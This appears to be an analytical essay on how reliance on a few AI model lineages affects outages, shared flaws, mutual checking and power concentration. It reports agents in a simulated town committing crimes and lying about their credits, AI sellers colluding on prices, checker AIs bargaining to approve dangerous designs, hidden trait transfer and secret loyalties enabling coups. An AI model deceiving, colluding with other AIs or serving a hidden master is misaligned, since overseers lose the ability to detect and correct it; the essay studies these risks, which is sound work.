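On November 23, 2026, requests to Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other Claude models began failing more often than usual. The errors lasted 78 minutes and affected the Claude app, Anthropic's coding tool and its API, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Switching from Opus to Haiku would not have reliably avoided them. Ten days earlier, McNeal's *Anthropic's Claude is experiencing a widespread outage, causing elevated errors* (2026) had reported another disruption to the same three services. In October, 44.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data were paying Anthropic, so an outage like this can interrupt work at a large share of companies.

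OpenAI had a longer outage in June 2025. A routine operating system update, not a fault in the models, cut many of its servers off from the network. OpenAI reported that error rates peaked at about 35% in ChatGPT and 25% in the API, and that full recovery took more than 15 hours.

Failures typically seem to come from the software and equipment used to run a model, rather than from the model itself. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 serious incidents at Microsoft and attributed about 60% to the inference engine, the software that runs a model on its chips. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source models and attributed them mainly to the users' own software, settings and equipment.

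Outages therefore tend to affect particular hosts rather than whole lineages. If one of the companies that host Kimi K3 goes down, its customers can send their work to copies of the same model elsewhere, and a gateway can do this automatically. But the new copy may lack the earlier conversation. *ContinuityBench* (2026) points out that gateways usually pass on only the current request, so the conversation is lost if only the failed provider stored it. An agent that resends its whole record at every step should lose less.

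Ems on rented hardware would have outages too. A clan with billions of members would probably use many data centers, so the failure of one center would stop some members of many clans but no entire clan. The danger would be greater if, as Hanson expected, most ems lived in a handful of cities.

### When someone withdraws the model

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on contract terms restricting mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). The Pentagon moved to end a contract worth up to $200 million and to make its contractors certify that they did not use Claude in their work. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon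 allowed six months for the change because many military and national security platforms already relied on Claude.

The move took longer than that. The Pentagon had planned to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August, but missed the deadline because several systems contained Claude, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. By September 10, about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers, according to an official cited in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. This included all the work on Maven, a Palantir system for sorting and analyzing intelligence. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

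Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts, with opposite results. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge replied that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law is meant to cover (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In August, a California judge had ruled against the government under a different law and found no good reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

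Whichever court was right, this worry about workers is new, because an army that employs thousands of lawyers doesn't have to fear that their law school will change them all overnight.

Emil Michael, the official who gave the 90% figure, said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of any dispute. He also said that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, though he had an obvious interest in presenting the change as a success. Still, in a little over six months, the Pentagon replaced most of what a deeply embedded supplier had provided. Similarity between rival models makes a second opinion less useful, but it probably also makes a replacement easier to find.

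Suppliers can withdraw access to a model too, as Anthropic did when it cut off customers who broke its rules. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once others have the file, although a government can still forbid its use.

If the members of an em clan governed themselves, no vendor could recall them. But they might all refuse a job for the same reason, and a government that objected to the clan's views could ban it. If companies owned the ems, as Caplan expected, an owner could withdraw every copy, much as Anthropic can withdraw a model.

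### A weakness in every copy

Suppose a business employs ten thousand bookkeepers, and each has a 1% chance of being fooled by a certain kind of forged invoice. If the bookkeepers are people with unrelated weaknesses, about 100 will be fooled, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. If they are all copies of one model, there is a 99% chance that none will be fooled and a 1% chance that all ten thousand will be. The average is 100 in both cases, but only the copies could make enough mistakes at once to bankrupt the business.

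A criminal also has reason to search much harder for a forgery that works on one copy, because it can then be used on the rest.

According to a 2024 proof by Wolf and colleagues, discussed in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), training can't rule out weaknesses of this kind. If a base model has any chance of producing a behavior, some prompt of limited length can bring it out, even after training meant to suppress it. The proof doesn't show that such a prompt is easy to find. But a prompt that works on one copy will usually work on other copies of the same released model, and may work on related models if their sellers haven't added different safeguards.

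A clan would share weaknesses too. A salesman who learned how to talk one John into a bad contract could try the same approach on billions of others, and every copy would have any defect in the original scan. Clan members would have some protection because their experiences differ, and the first John to lose money could warn the rest.

### Ten agents in a simulated town

Akkil and colleagues' experiment shows what can happen when a whole population runs on one model. They put ten agents in a simulated town with more than 40 locations and gave each agent a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator. The agents had more than 120 tools, kept memories, could pass laws by a 70% vote and had to earn energy to survive. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents had tools for committing some of these crimes.

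The researchers ran five versions of the town for 15 days. In four of them, all ten agents used the same model, with a different model in each version. In the fifth, the agents used a mixture of the four models. The crime figures below count thefts, assaults and arson, and come from Emergence AI's own account, *Emergence World*.

| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
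| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 |
| Mixture | 3 | 352 |

For the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues' paper gives 237 crimes instead of 352, and neither source explains the difference.

GPT-5-mini is the clearest example of a shared weakness. Its agents committed almost no crimes, but all ten died because they didn't do what was necessary to survive. Among ten different people, somebody would probably have noticed the problem.

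In every town with a single model, either all the agents survived or none did. Only the mixed town had both survivors and deaths. Weaknesses shared by copies could explain this pattern, but the agents in a town also shared its dangers. Once some of them stop cooperating or start burning buildings, the others may die whatever model they use. Ten deaths in one town are therefore closer to one observation than to ten.

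Akkil and colleagues report only one run for each town. If the model made no difference and each town had an even chance of dying out, exactly two of the four single-model towns would die out 37.5% of the time. The researchers say they ran each version several times and the general outcome was consistent, which is more reassuring, but they don't publish the other results or make statistical claims about which model is better. They also used cheap models, such as "mini" and "flash" versions, so the results may not apply to the same companies' best models.

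Results from the mixed town suggest that sharing weights does not guarantee similar behavior. Of its three Gemini agents, Flora committed 114 crimes, Mira 102 and Anchor three. Grok's agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Emergence AI emphasizes that Claude's agents, peaceful among themselves, took up coercion and theft in the mixed town, but the evidence for this is thin, at three crimes in 8,168 actions.

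The crime figures also did not reveal a fault in the Claude town, so an employer who tested these models only for theft and violence would have found nothing wrong with Claude. Agents there repeatedly told others that they had run out of credits and would shut down without help, when records showed they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such lies, more than in any other town. The Grok town had four, but it lasted only about four days, so its daily rate was almost as high.

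### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model's descendants start with its weights and therefore its dispositions, although later training may remove some of those dispositions. A disposition can also reach a related model through training data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers give one copy of a model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You love owls". They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers and discard any answer that refers to owls. They then train another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers. After this training, the student answers "owl" much more often when asked for its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that traits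 could also pass through code and written reasoning.

The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and the student start from the same model. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) summarizes a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps explain why. In a simplified version, the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change δ. Let *J* be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One small step of training the student to match them changes its weights by

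ηJᵀJδ,

where η is the size of the step. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply it by δ:

δ · ηJᵀJδ = η|Jδ|².

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer, whatever the outputs are about. A student that started from different weights would have a different *J*, and the result could then be negative.

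The theorem covers a very small step and doesn't determine which traits will appear. Blank and colleagues found a more specific mechanism. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it was producing numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Different models represent the same idea by different directions, which would explain why the trait doesn't pass between them. For example, directions from OLMo, an openly documented model, helped it predict numbers written by another OLMo model of the same family, but not numbers written by Qwen.

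Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) later argued, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving a model's weights unchanged and learning a small addition to them. In one of their tests, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% afterwards. When they used a much larger addition, the figure after training was only about 10%, and the effect generally disappeared when they trained all the weights.

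The transfer also depended on the wording around the question. The student that had reached 50.4% mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction it had seen in training. Preferences for some animals never transferred, and Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. Blank and colleagues agree that the effect requires LoRA or a similar method. Cloud and colleagues did find it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's training service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

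Subliminal learning is therefore probably a minor way for models to pass on dispositions at present, compared with copying the weights, but it may be hard to notice. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found patterns of transfer between different traits, which researchers can miss if they test only for the trait they gave the teacher. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found that when a student learned a preference for an animal from numbers, the preference also changed the pictures produced by an image generator that used the student to interpret prompts.

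Unlike the error rates, these experiments give a reason to count lineages, because hidden traits seem to depend much more on a common origin than ordinary mistakes do. If Moonshot did train its models on OpenAI's outputs, the models probably didn't acquire hidden traits that way. The risk is greater when a company trains one Kimi model on the outputs of another.

Members of a clan would share dispositions much more fully, because they would all start with one person's character. Employers could at least learn about that character, since the original had lived among other people for years and could provide references. The makers of a new base model have only their own tests and whatever they can learn from its weights.

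### One repair for every copy

Concentration also makes faults easier to repair. At 9:50 on November 23, Anthropic announced that it was investigating the failures. It reported that it had found the cause by 9:58 and deployed a fix by 10:08. IsAIDownNow recorded normal service an hour later. That one fix restored all the affected models for their customers. If ten thousand human bookkeepers had learned a tax rule wrong, someone would have to find and correct each of them.

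Inspection has the same advantage, because it is a fixed cost. A $1 million examination of the software bookkeeper would add only 5 cents an hour to the cost of ten thousand copies working 2,000 hours each. The same sum spread over ten thousand people would be $100 each, enough for a short interview. Researchers can also run a model through the same test a million times, or look inside it. Amjith and colleagues developed a method that identifies a hidden trait from a single trained model's weights. It worked for nearly every student model they tried, including some whose trait did not appear in generated pictures. If there were only a few important lineages, experts could examine each in a depth that would be impossible with thousands.

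A supplier that can repair every copy can also break them all with a bad update. An OpenAI outage in 2025 began with a routine update, and the company responded by turning off automatic daily updates on the affected servers. A supplier can update a few copies first and wait for problems to appear, although a security flaw may not leave it much time.

Repairs are also slower for open-weight models. Moonshot can publish a corrected version of Kimi, but it can't make anyone install it. A company that trained its own product on the old weights may have to repeat that training. In the family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, correcting the base model would not fix the other 146 models until their developers rebuilt them.

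The advantage of a common repair depends on finding the fault before it does lasting damage. Ranganathan and colleagues report that automatic systems detected about 74% of Microsoft's incidents, but an outage is easy to detect because requests stop working. A model with a hidden disposition may work well until a situation arises where that disposition matters. For small, frequent mistakes, a single lineage that improves with every correction is probably better than many separate workers. Correction comes too late for a mistake that can't be undone, like the one that killed all ten Grok agents in four days.

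Clans would benefit less from shared repairs, because their members would have separate memories and careers. The clan would have to teach each member separately, unless the members agreed to be replaced by copies of one retrained member.

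## Whether rival AIs can check one another when they share base models

A hidden fault in one lineage does less harm if AIs outside it can notice the results and resist. People already rely on rivals this way, as when auditors check accounts or one country's army deters another's. Several writers expect AIs to check each other too, so that nobody would have to make every AI trustworthy. They mostly imagined many different AIs, but most of today's AIs descend from a few base models.

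### The argument in four premises

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Robin Hanson wrote that he expected many organizations to supply many AIs, and the best AI in each area to have many competitors of similar ability. He argued that law and competition would then push suppliers to make their AIs behave.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could make it hard for AIs to collude against them by designing AIs with different abilities, knowledge and roles. He adapted the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which describes AIs that compete to propose and criticize plans. People choose among the plans, and other AIs carry out the work and monitor it.

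Together, the two cases give a balance-of-power argument with four premises:

1. Many agents have comparable power.
2. They do not all act together.
3. Each can detect and resist misconduct by the others.
4. Law and trade make keeping the rules pay.

### How many agents there are

Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) compares the fear of a few all-powerful AIs to Marx and Engels' prediction that monopolists would take over every industry and then merge. Most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to grow that large. A firm gains by making something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when a contract with an outside supplier is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

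Hanson thought Drexler was making a similar argument about tasks. If separate firms supply many narrow AI services, no service has a task broad enough to give it a reason to take over the world. One critic Hanson quoted replied that combining the services would be more efficient if many of them need similar abilities.

Both were partly right. Companies sell a great many separate AI services, but many depend on a few developers' base models, as Harvey's and Cursor's do on Moonshot's. The number of services therefore supports the first premise much better than the number of base-model lineages does.

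Hanson suggested that anyone worried about very large AI firms should remove things that favor large firms, such as patent pools and the fixed cost of complying with regulation. Removing these would do little to lower the cost of training, which is probably the main reason there are so few competitive base models.

### Four reasons why two auditors might fail

Suppose a company has two AIs audit each other's work, and both let a fraud through. This could happen for at least four reasons, which need different remedies.

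| Reason | What happened | Would a different base model help? | Would a different employer help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common flaw | Neither AI recognized the fraud | Yes, if its training data differ enough | Not much |
| Common goal | Both wanted what the fraud would achieve | Probably | Only if instructions outweigh the goal |
| Agreement | Each ignored the other's fraud in return for the same favor | Somewhat, because unlike AIs predict each other less well | Yes, if the employers' interests conflict |
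| Common owner | The owner told both to approve it | No | Yes |

Auditors can share a flaw without intending to or knowing of each other. Shared flaws are also the best documented of the four, since researchers have measured how often models fail on the same items. The evidence for the other three is more mixed.

### Copies that share a goal

Copies with identical values do not always share a goal. Two copies of a lawyer have opposite goals if each wants their own client to win, but they are on the same side, whoever employs them, if both want a particular law repealed. Hanson noted in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that similar tastes can cause conflict, because people who all love sea views compete for the same houses. He thought that peace among strangers depends much more on commitments and monitoring than on similarity.

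Shulman described how a group of emulations might acquire a shared goal and keep it. The group would exhaustively test one emulation's loyalties, using staged situations and inspecting its software, and save that version. The group would then run copies of it for short periods, replacing each one before experience could change its values. Billions of these copies could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, perhaps with one copy assigned to watch each of the other residents.

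Shulman argued that, because of such devotion, the threat of retaliation that keeps the peace between ordinary nations might not deter a superorganism. Suppose either of two powers could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. People who care about their own survival would see a 90% chance of death and hold back. A superorganism would regard the loss as no worse than its daily deletion and replacement of copies, and could soon rebuild its numbers with captured resources.

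Hanson replied at Overcoming Bias that even minds with perfectly matched values can still coordinate quite poorly. He also suspected that a mind made more loyal than people already are would lose something else, such as mental agility. But he accepted that workers copied from the same trained emulation would find it somewhat easier to coordinate.

Language models already start each task from a saved version, as Shulman imagined, and a short task gives their values little time to drift. There is much less evidence that copies of a model are devoted to a common cause. In Emergence AI's mixed town, even copies of the same model differed greatly in how many crimes they committed.

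### Bargains among advanced AIs

AIs with different goals might still make a deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if people build it under present conditions, argues that twenty superintelligent AIs would cooperate and leave humanity out, because they could all gain from it and each could model the others' reasoning well enough to know whether they would keep a promise. Humans could not model the AIs that well, so they could not join the deal.

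In his example, one AI designs a powerful machine and a second checks the design for danger. The first AI secretly aims to make as many staples as possible, and the second aims to make paperclips. People chose them because their goals differ. But if the checker can verify that the designer is committed to sharing the universe equally, it will gain by approving a design that lets them take over. They would not need a secret channel, because the checker could work out the offer for itself.

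In an online exchange, Drexler told Yudkowsky that dismissing a promising approach would take something like a theorem. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He accepted that relatively weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but doubted that they could protect anyone from stronger AIs built a few months later. They thus disagree partly about how capable the checking AIs would have to be.

Yudkowsky's argument applies to unrelated AIs too, so a greater variety of base models would not refute it. But copies of one model may need less ability to reach such a bargain, because each can predict the others by considering what it would do itself. They may also have less reason to betray each other. If people retire every AI involved in a plot except the first to report it, an AI that cares about its own survival has a reason to report. A copy may care only about a goal that its fellow copies will pursue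 just as well, which would give it less reason to do so.

Whoever has the weights can also use copies to predict what a model will do, by running it thousands of times, offering it a corrupt bargain each time and counting how often it accepts. This is an advantage over investigating people, but it works only if the model can't tell the test from a real offer.

Drexler listed six conditions that make collusion easier:

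- There are few actors.
- The plot can succeed even if some refuse to join.
- The actors are similar.
- They can communicate freely.
- They make repeated decisions that others can observe.
- They all know that these conditions hold.

Only the third follows directly from using one base model. The system's designer has some control over the other five and can, for example, limit communication or withhold information about the other participants. Drexler thought designers would often have practical reasons to do this anyway. But work that benefits from teamwork, like the Claude agents' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, will often create the conditions that make collusion easier.

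### Copies in economic games

If copies do favor each other, they should do so in economic games. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a public goods game in which each player gets 10 points a round and chooses how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it evenly. With two players, someone who contributes a point gets back only 0.8, so a selfish player should keep everything. But if the other player is certain to make the same choice, each point contributed brings back 1.6. A selfish player who believes its opponent is an exact copy could therefore have a reason to contribute.

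The researchers told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing themselves. In the first two studies the second statement was false, since GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 was playing Qwen3. In the first study, most models instructed to maximize their own payoff gave more when told they were playing themselves. Most of those instructed to put collective welfare first gave less when told this. The largest differences were about four points. The effects were smaller when the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped reminding the models who their opponent was.

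A third study used four real copies of the same model. When told to favor the group, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more if it knew that the others were copies. Llama 4, when told to be selfish, contributed less if it knew. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that knowing the others are copies can make a model either more or less cooperative.

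*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested a more direct signal by telling models that another agent's reasoning was a certain percentage similar to their own, and that both agents were trying to maximize their own points. It reports that such signals can lead models to cooperate. If this cooperation depends on the signal, a company could reduce it by not telling its AIs which model they are dealing with, although they might be able to guess.

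Who trained a model also seems to matter. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that cooperation varies 48-fold across models, and that the provider explains more of the variation in cooperation and trust than size, reasoning ability or generation does. In games where one player proposes how to divide a sum, Anthropic's models offer 40–50% of it, and OpenAI's newest models offer less. Checkers from one company may therefore share a tendency to go along with others, or to refuse, even if they are separate releases.

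### Copies that set prices

Price-setting is a closer test of the balance-of-power argument, because a rival that should keep prices down can instead help keep them up. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four AI sellers set prices for 200 rounds. The sellers could not communicate and were told only to maximize long-run profit. They saw prices from the last 20 rounds and could write themselves short notes. Full competition would give a price of 1.33, and a monopolist would charge 2.05.

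Lee tested cheap models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI, running each combination 20 times. In the table, a profit score of 0 means sellers earned what they would under competition, and 1 means they earned as much as a monopoly would.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit score |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
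| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

The negative score for GPT doesn't mean that it competed. Its prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying.

Mixing two models did not reliably restore competition. Gemini and Claude together came closer to monopoly profits than either did alone, and the average score across all mixtures was not significantly lower than for single-model markets. The market with one of each model was far more competitive. Its difference from the single-model average was statistically significant on its own, but not after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures. Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of the same model colluded no more than pairs from different companies.

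Some apparent agreements among copies may come from a shared flaw. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at exactly 3.00. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers all kept that price. They described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition.

### Three checkers

Other AIs usually have to detect misconduct before they can resist it. Suppose three AIs check for fraud, and each misses 10% of cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss the same case 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of the time. If the AIs are identical and always give the same answers, all three miss the same 10% of cases.

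Most real groups are somewhere in between. With an error correlation of 0.40, the average between different models in the prediction-market experiment, the first checker misses 10% of frauds and the second misses 46% of those. A simple model of how frauds vary in difficulty has the third miss 61% of what is left. All three then miss 0.1 × 0.46 × 0.61, or 2.8%. For any error rate *p* and correlation ρ, the formula is

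chance that all three miss = p × (p(1 − ρ) + ρ) × (p(1 − ρ) + 2ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ).

| Error correlation | Two checkers miss | Three miss | Ten miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | almost none |
| 0.2 (people, roughly) | 2.8% | 1.1% | 0.04% |
| 0.40 (different models) | 4.6% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.68 (same model) | 7.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

These figures are probably too optimistic for AI, because Chen found that large groups of models all fail at once more often than their average correlations suggest. The figures also assume that frauds occur at random, but a dishonest AI would look for one that the checkers miss, and if it is a copy of the checkers, it can test on itself whether they would catch a fraud. Extra checkers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of honest work and their mistakes are unrelated, ten checkers together will flag almost 10% of it.

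Others may find misconduct hard to stop even after they detect it. A customer that depends on one lineage for half its work can't easily switch it off, as the Pentagon found with Claude.

Shulman proposed a form of monitoring that might work with only a few lineages. Two powers that distrust each other could form joint inspection teams with members from each side's lineage, any of whom could raise the alarm independently. The teams' messages would be short and public, to prevent coded communication, and the powers would regularly restore the members to a saved state so that neither side could use what they learned. Shulman saw this mainly as a way for superorganisms to form a single world authority. But the same teams could help rivals check each other without merging, provided the two lineages don't share the flaw the teams are looking for.

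### Lawyers from the same school

The best reply to worries about shared base models is that an agent's origin need not determine whose side it is on. Two lawyers may learn the same law from the same teachers and still fight hard for opposing clients. Similarly, one copy of a model could prepare a company's tax return while another, working for the government, looks for mistakes in it. The two copies would have different instructions, see different documents and succeed at each other's expense.

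*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that copies of the same model collude less when their instructions or information differ. In its experiments, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 acted as sellers and set prices. When both were told to care about long-run profit, they charged 22% more than the competitive price. That markup fell to 10% when one was told to care only about the short run, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices.

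Patience matters because a cheat gains now and loses later. In Lee's market, a seller earns 0.20 a round if all four charge the monopoly price. If it undercuts the others by charging 1.50, it earns 0.34 for one round. If the others respond by competing from then on, it earns only 0.08 a round afterwards. Suppose the seller values each round's profit at a fraction δ of the previous round's. Collusion is then worth keeping up if

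δ ≥ (0.34 − 0.20) ÷ (0.34 − 0.08) = 0.54.

A seller who cares too little about the next round will cheat on the others. An employer could therefore use instructions to break up some collusion without changing the model.

The experiment supports diversity less than it may seem to. Two short-sighted copies charged about the competitive price, so the 10% for a mixed pair is close to the midpoint between 0% and 22%. The lower price might come from having one impatient seller, with no extra benefit from the two being different. Limiting price data seems more useful, because an employer can do that without making an AI short-sighted.

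Keppo and colleagues also found that price increases were 36% with three patient copies, 11% with four and only 3% with five. This suggests that enough copies will compete even if they share all their weights, but the result may depend on the model. Lee's four DeepSeek sellers charged about 13% more than the competitive price, similar to the 11% that Keppo and colleagues found with four copies, while four Claude sellers charged 43% more.

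Opposed instructions seem more helpful against collusion than against shared flaws. If both AIs learned the same mistaken rule, neither will notice when the other relies on it. In the prediction-market experiment, giving copies different roles made their errors only somewhat less alike. And if training has given a model a goal that outweighs its instructions, having its copies work for different employers won't solve the problem, because they will all secretly pursue that goal.

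### Whether keeping the rules pays

According to Hanson, economists think punishment, social disapproval, and the danger that one violent seizure will lead to another do more than kindness to keep people from breaking laws or seizing each other's property. Someone who joins a coalition to rob retirees may be the next coalition's target. *The case for AI property rights* applies the same reasoning to AIs, which would have more to lose from a rebellion if they owned property.

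Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law gives humans and AIs a reason to strike first, because each side does better by disabling the other even though both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that a long series of small trades could become worth more than a conflict. Hanson expects competition to keep AIs' wages close to subsistence, so he thinks people would lose little by leaving AIs free.

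Concentration weakens the fear of being the next target after a seizure. In the earlier example of 300 clans, even the largest would need many allies for a seizure, and those allies could later turn on it. A lineage with most of the force and a common goal would need no allies, and its copies might trust each other not to start a second seizure. Punishing a few copies would do little to deter such a lineage, so a court would have to threaten to take away its hardware or its right to run at all.

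For now, the law mostly has to act on AIs through their owners. Hanson suggested wider liability, and perhaps compulsory insurance, where an AI's failures could hurt outsiders more than the organizations behind it. With few suppliers, it is easier to find a company that can pay damages. But the harshest penalties are less credible, since closing one company could stop a large part of the economy's work.

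Some evidence suggests that AIs respond to enforcement. In an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, outside enforcement reduced collusion, but telling the models not to collude did not. Keppo and colleagues found that instructions to avoid collusion did affect GPT-5-mini, so whether such instructions work may depend on the model or the wording. Neither experiment involved AIs that could resist the enforcer.

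### When the owner is the danger

Companies can have an incentive to check one another even when their models share blind spots. Seven bookkeeping companies that share a base model would gladly expose each other's frauds, but their AIs might all overlook the same one. Conversely, a company could own AIs from five different lineages that catch each other's mistakes, and still order all five to help it do something illegal.

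Hanson wrote in Quillette that the worst failures in his scenario would look like military coups, or like managers stealing from a firm's owners, and that such cases "usually don't threaten the rest of the world". This is less reassuring if the organization is itself a large part of the world, as it would be if one company ran a large share of all labor or if the coup were against the government of a powerful country.

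In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove one of the main obstacles to seizing power, the need for many people's help. Leaders of a company or a government could replace soldiers and officials with AIs loyal only to them. Someone could secretly train AIs to serve a hidden master while appearing to work normally for everyone else. Or a small group could keep the most capable AIs to itself and use them to plan a coup.

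If a plot needs 500 officials and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If 500 copies of one model do the work instead, and all make the same decision with a 1% chance of reporting, the chance that none reports it is 99%. Large conspiracies among people tend to fail partly because somebody talks, and replacing those people with copies of one model could remove that protection.

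Copying could also strengthen it. If developers train a model to refuse such orders and the training works, all 500 copies will refuse. The outcome depends on who controls the training and whether outsiders can inspect it. A secret loyalty in an open-weight base model could pass to products from many companies, including those a government bought from different suppliers for safety.

Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, access to the most capable systems for more than one group, and rules against using AI to help with coups. Access for several groups does most to preserve a balance between owners, but it gives little protection if all of them would accept the same order. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on military use, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. A company can limit what a government does with AI only if its rivals also refuse or can't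 do the job.

### How many unlike lineages would be enough

Counting running copies makes the first premise look far stronger than it is. The argument is easier to defend if it relies on separately owned lineages that make different mistakes, with courts able to act against their owners. This version covers ordinary fraud and failures by AIs that can't yet make the kind of bargain Yudkowsky describes, but adding lineages might not help against AIs that can.

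To resist the lineages that fail, the sound ones must have more power combined. If all lineages have equal power, it takes three to withstand the failure of one, and five to withstand the failure of two. If their power is unequal, the largest share matters more than the number of lineages. If power followed API spending, the other lineages combined could not outweigh one with Anthropic's 55% share.

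Detection depends more on how different the lineages are. Suppose each checker misses 10% of frauds, and no more than 1% should get past all of them. Under the same model as before, this takes two lineages if their errors are unrelated, four if they are about as different as people, and seven if their errors have the correlation of 0.40. At the correlation of 0.77 that Spiro measured among three leading models' forecasts, it would take thousands.

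A reasonable target is therefore five to seven separately owned lineages of roughly equal power, with models not much more alike than those in the prediction-market experiment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are already six developers, though their shares are very unequal. It is less clear whether their models are different enough. Having one of the six train on data the others don't have might add more protection than a seventh developer that trained on the same public text.

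## Whether the concentration will last

Over the next few years, probably only a few companies will be able to afford to develop the most capable AI models. The work could still be spread across many model lineages and products, or concentrated in a few. If OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers left at the frontier, a dozen others could still supply older, cheaper models for most office jobs, or the two could supply nearly everything.

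### Companies, lineages and products

Few companies are at the frontier now. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to them than any Gemini model had been since February.

More lineages than that are in wide use, though far fewer than developers publish, and there are even more products than lineages. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, counted four substantive providers of closed models and many more of open-weight ones, but called the adoption of open models "brutally concentrated".

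Two legal essays represent the main positions. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who study the regulation of monopolies, argue that AI has the features of a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that it doesn't. Neither side explicitly forecasts all three numbers, so the table is partly a reconstruction.

| | If AI fragments | If AI concentrates |
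|---|---|---|
| Companies at the frontier | About four, with the lead changing hands | One or two |
| Lineages in wide use | Many, because followers can cheaply match recent models | Few, because only the leaders can pay for training |
| Products | Many, built on whichever model is cheapest | Fewer, as model owners sell finished products |

Goldstein and Salib accept that roughly four firms dominate the frontier, so the two sides disagree least about that. They disagree mainly about how much this dominance matters when other developers are only a few months behind.

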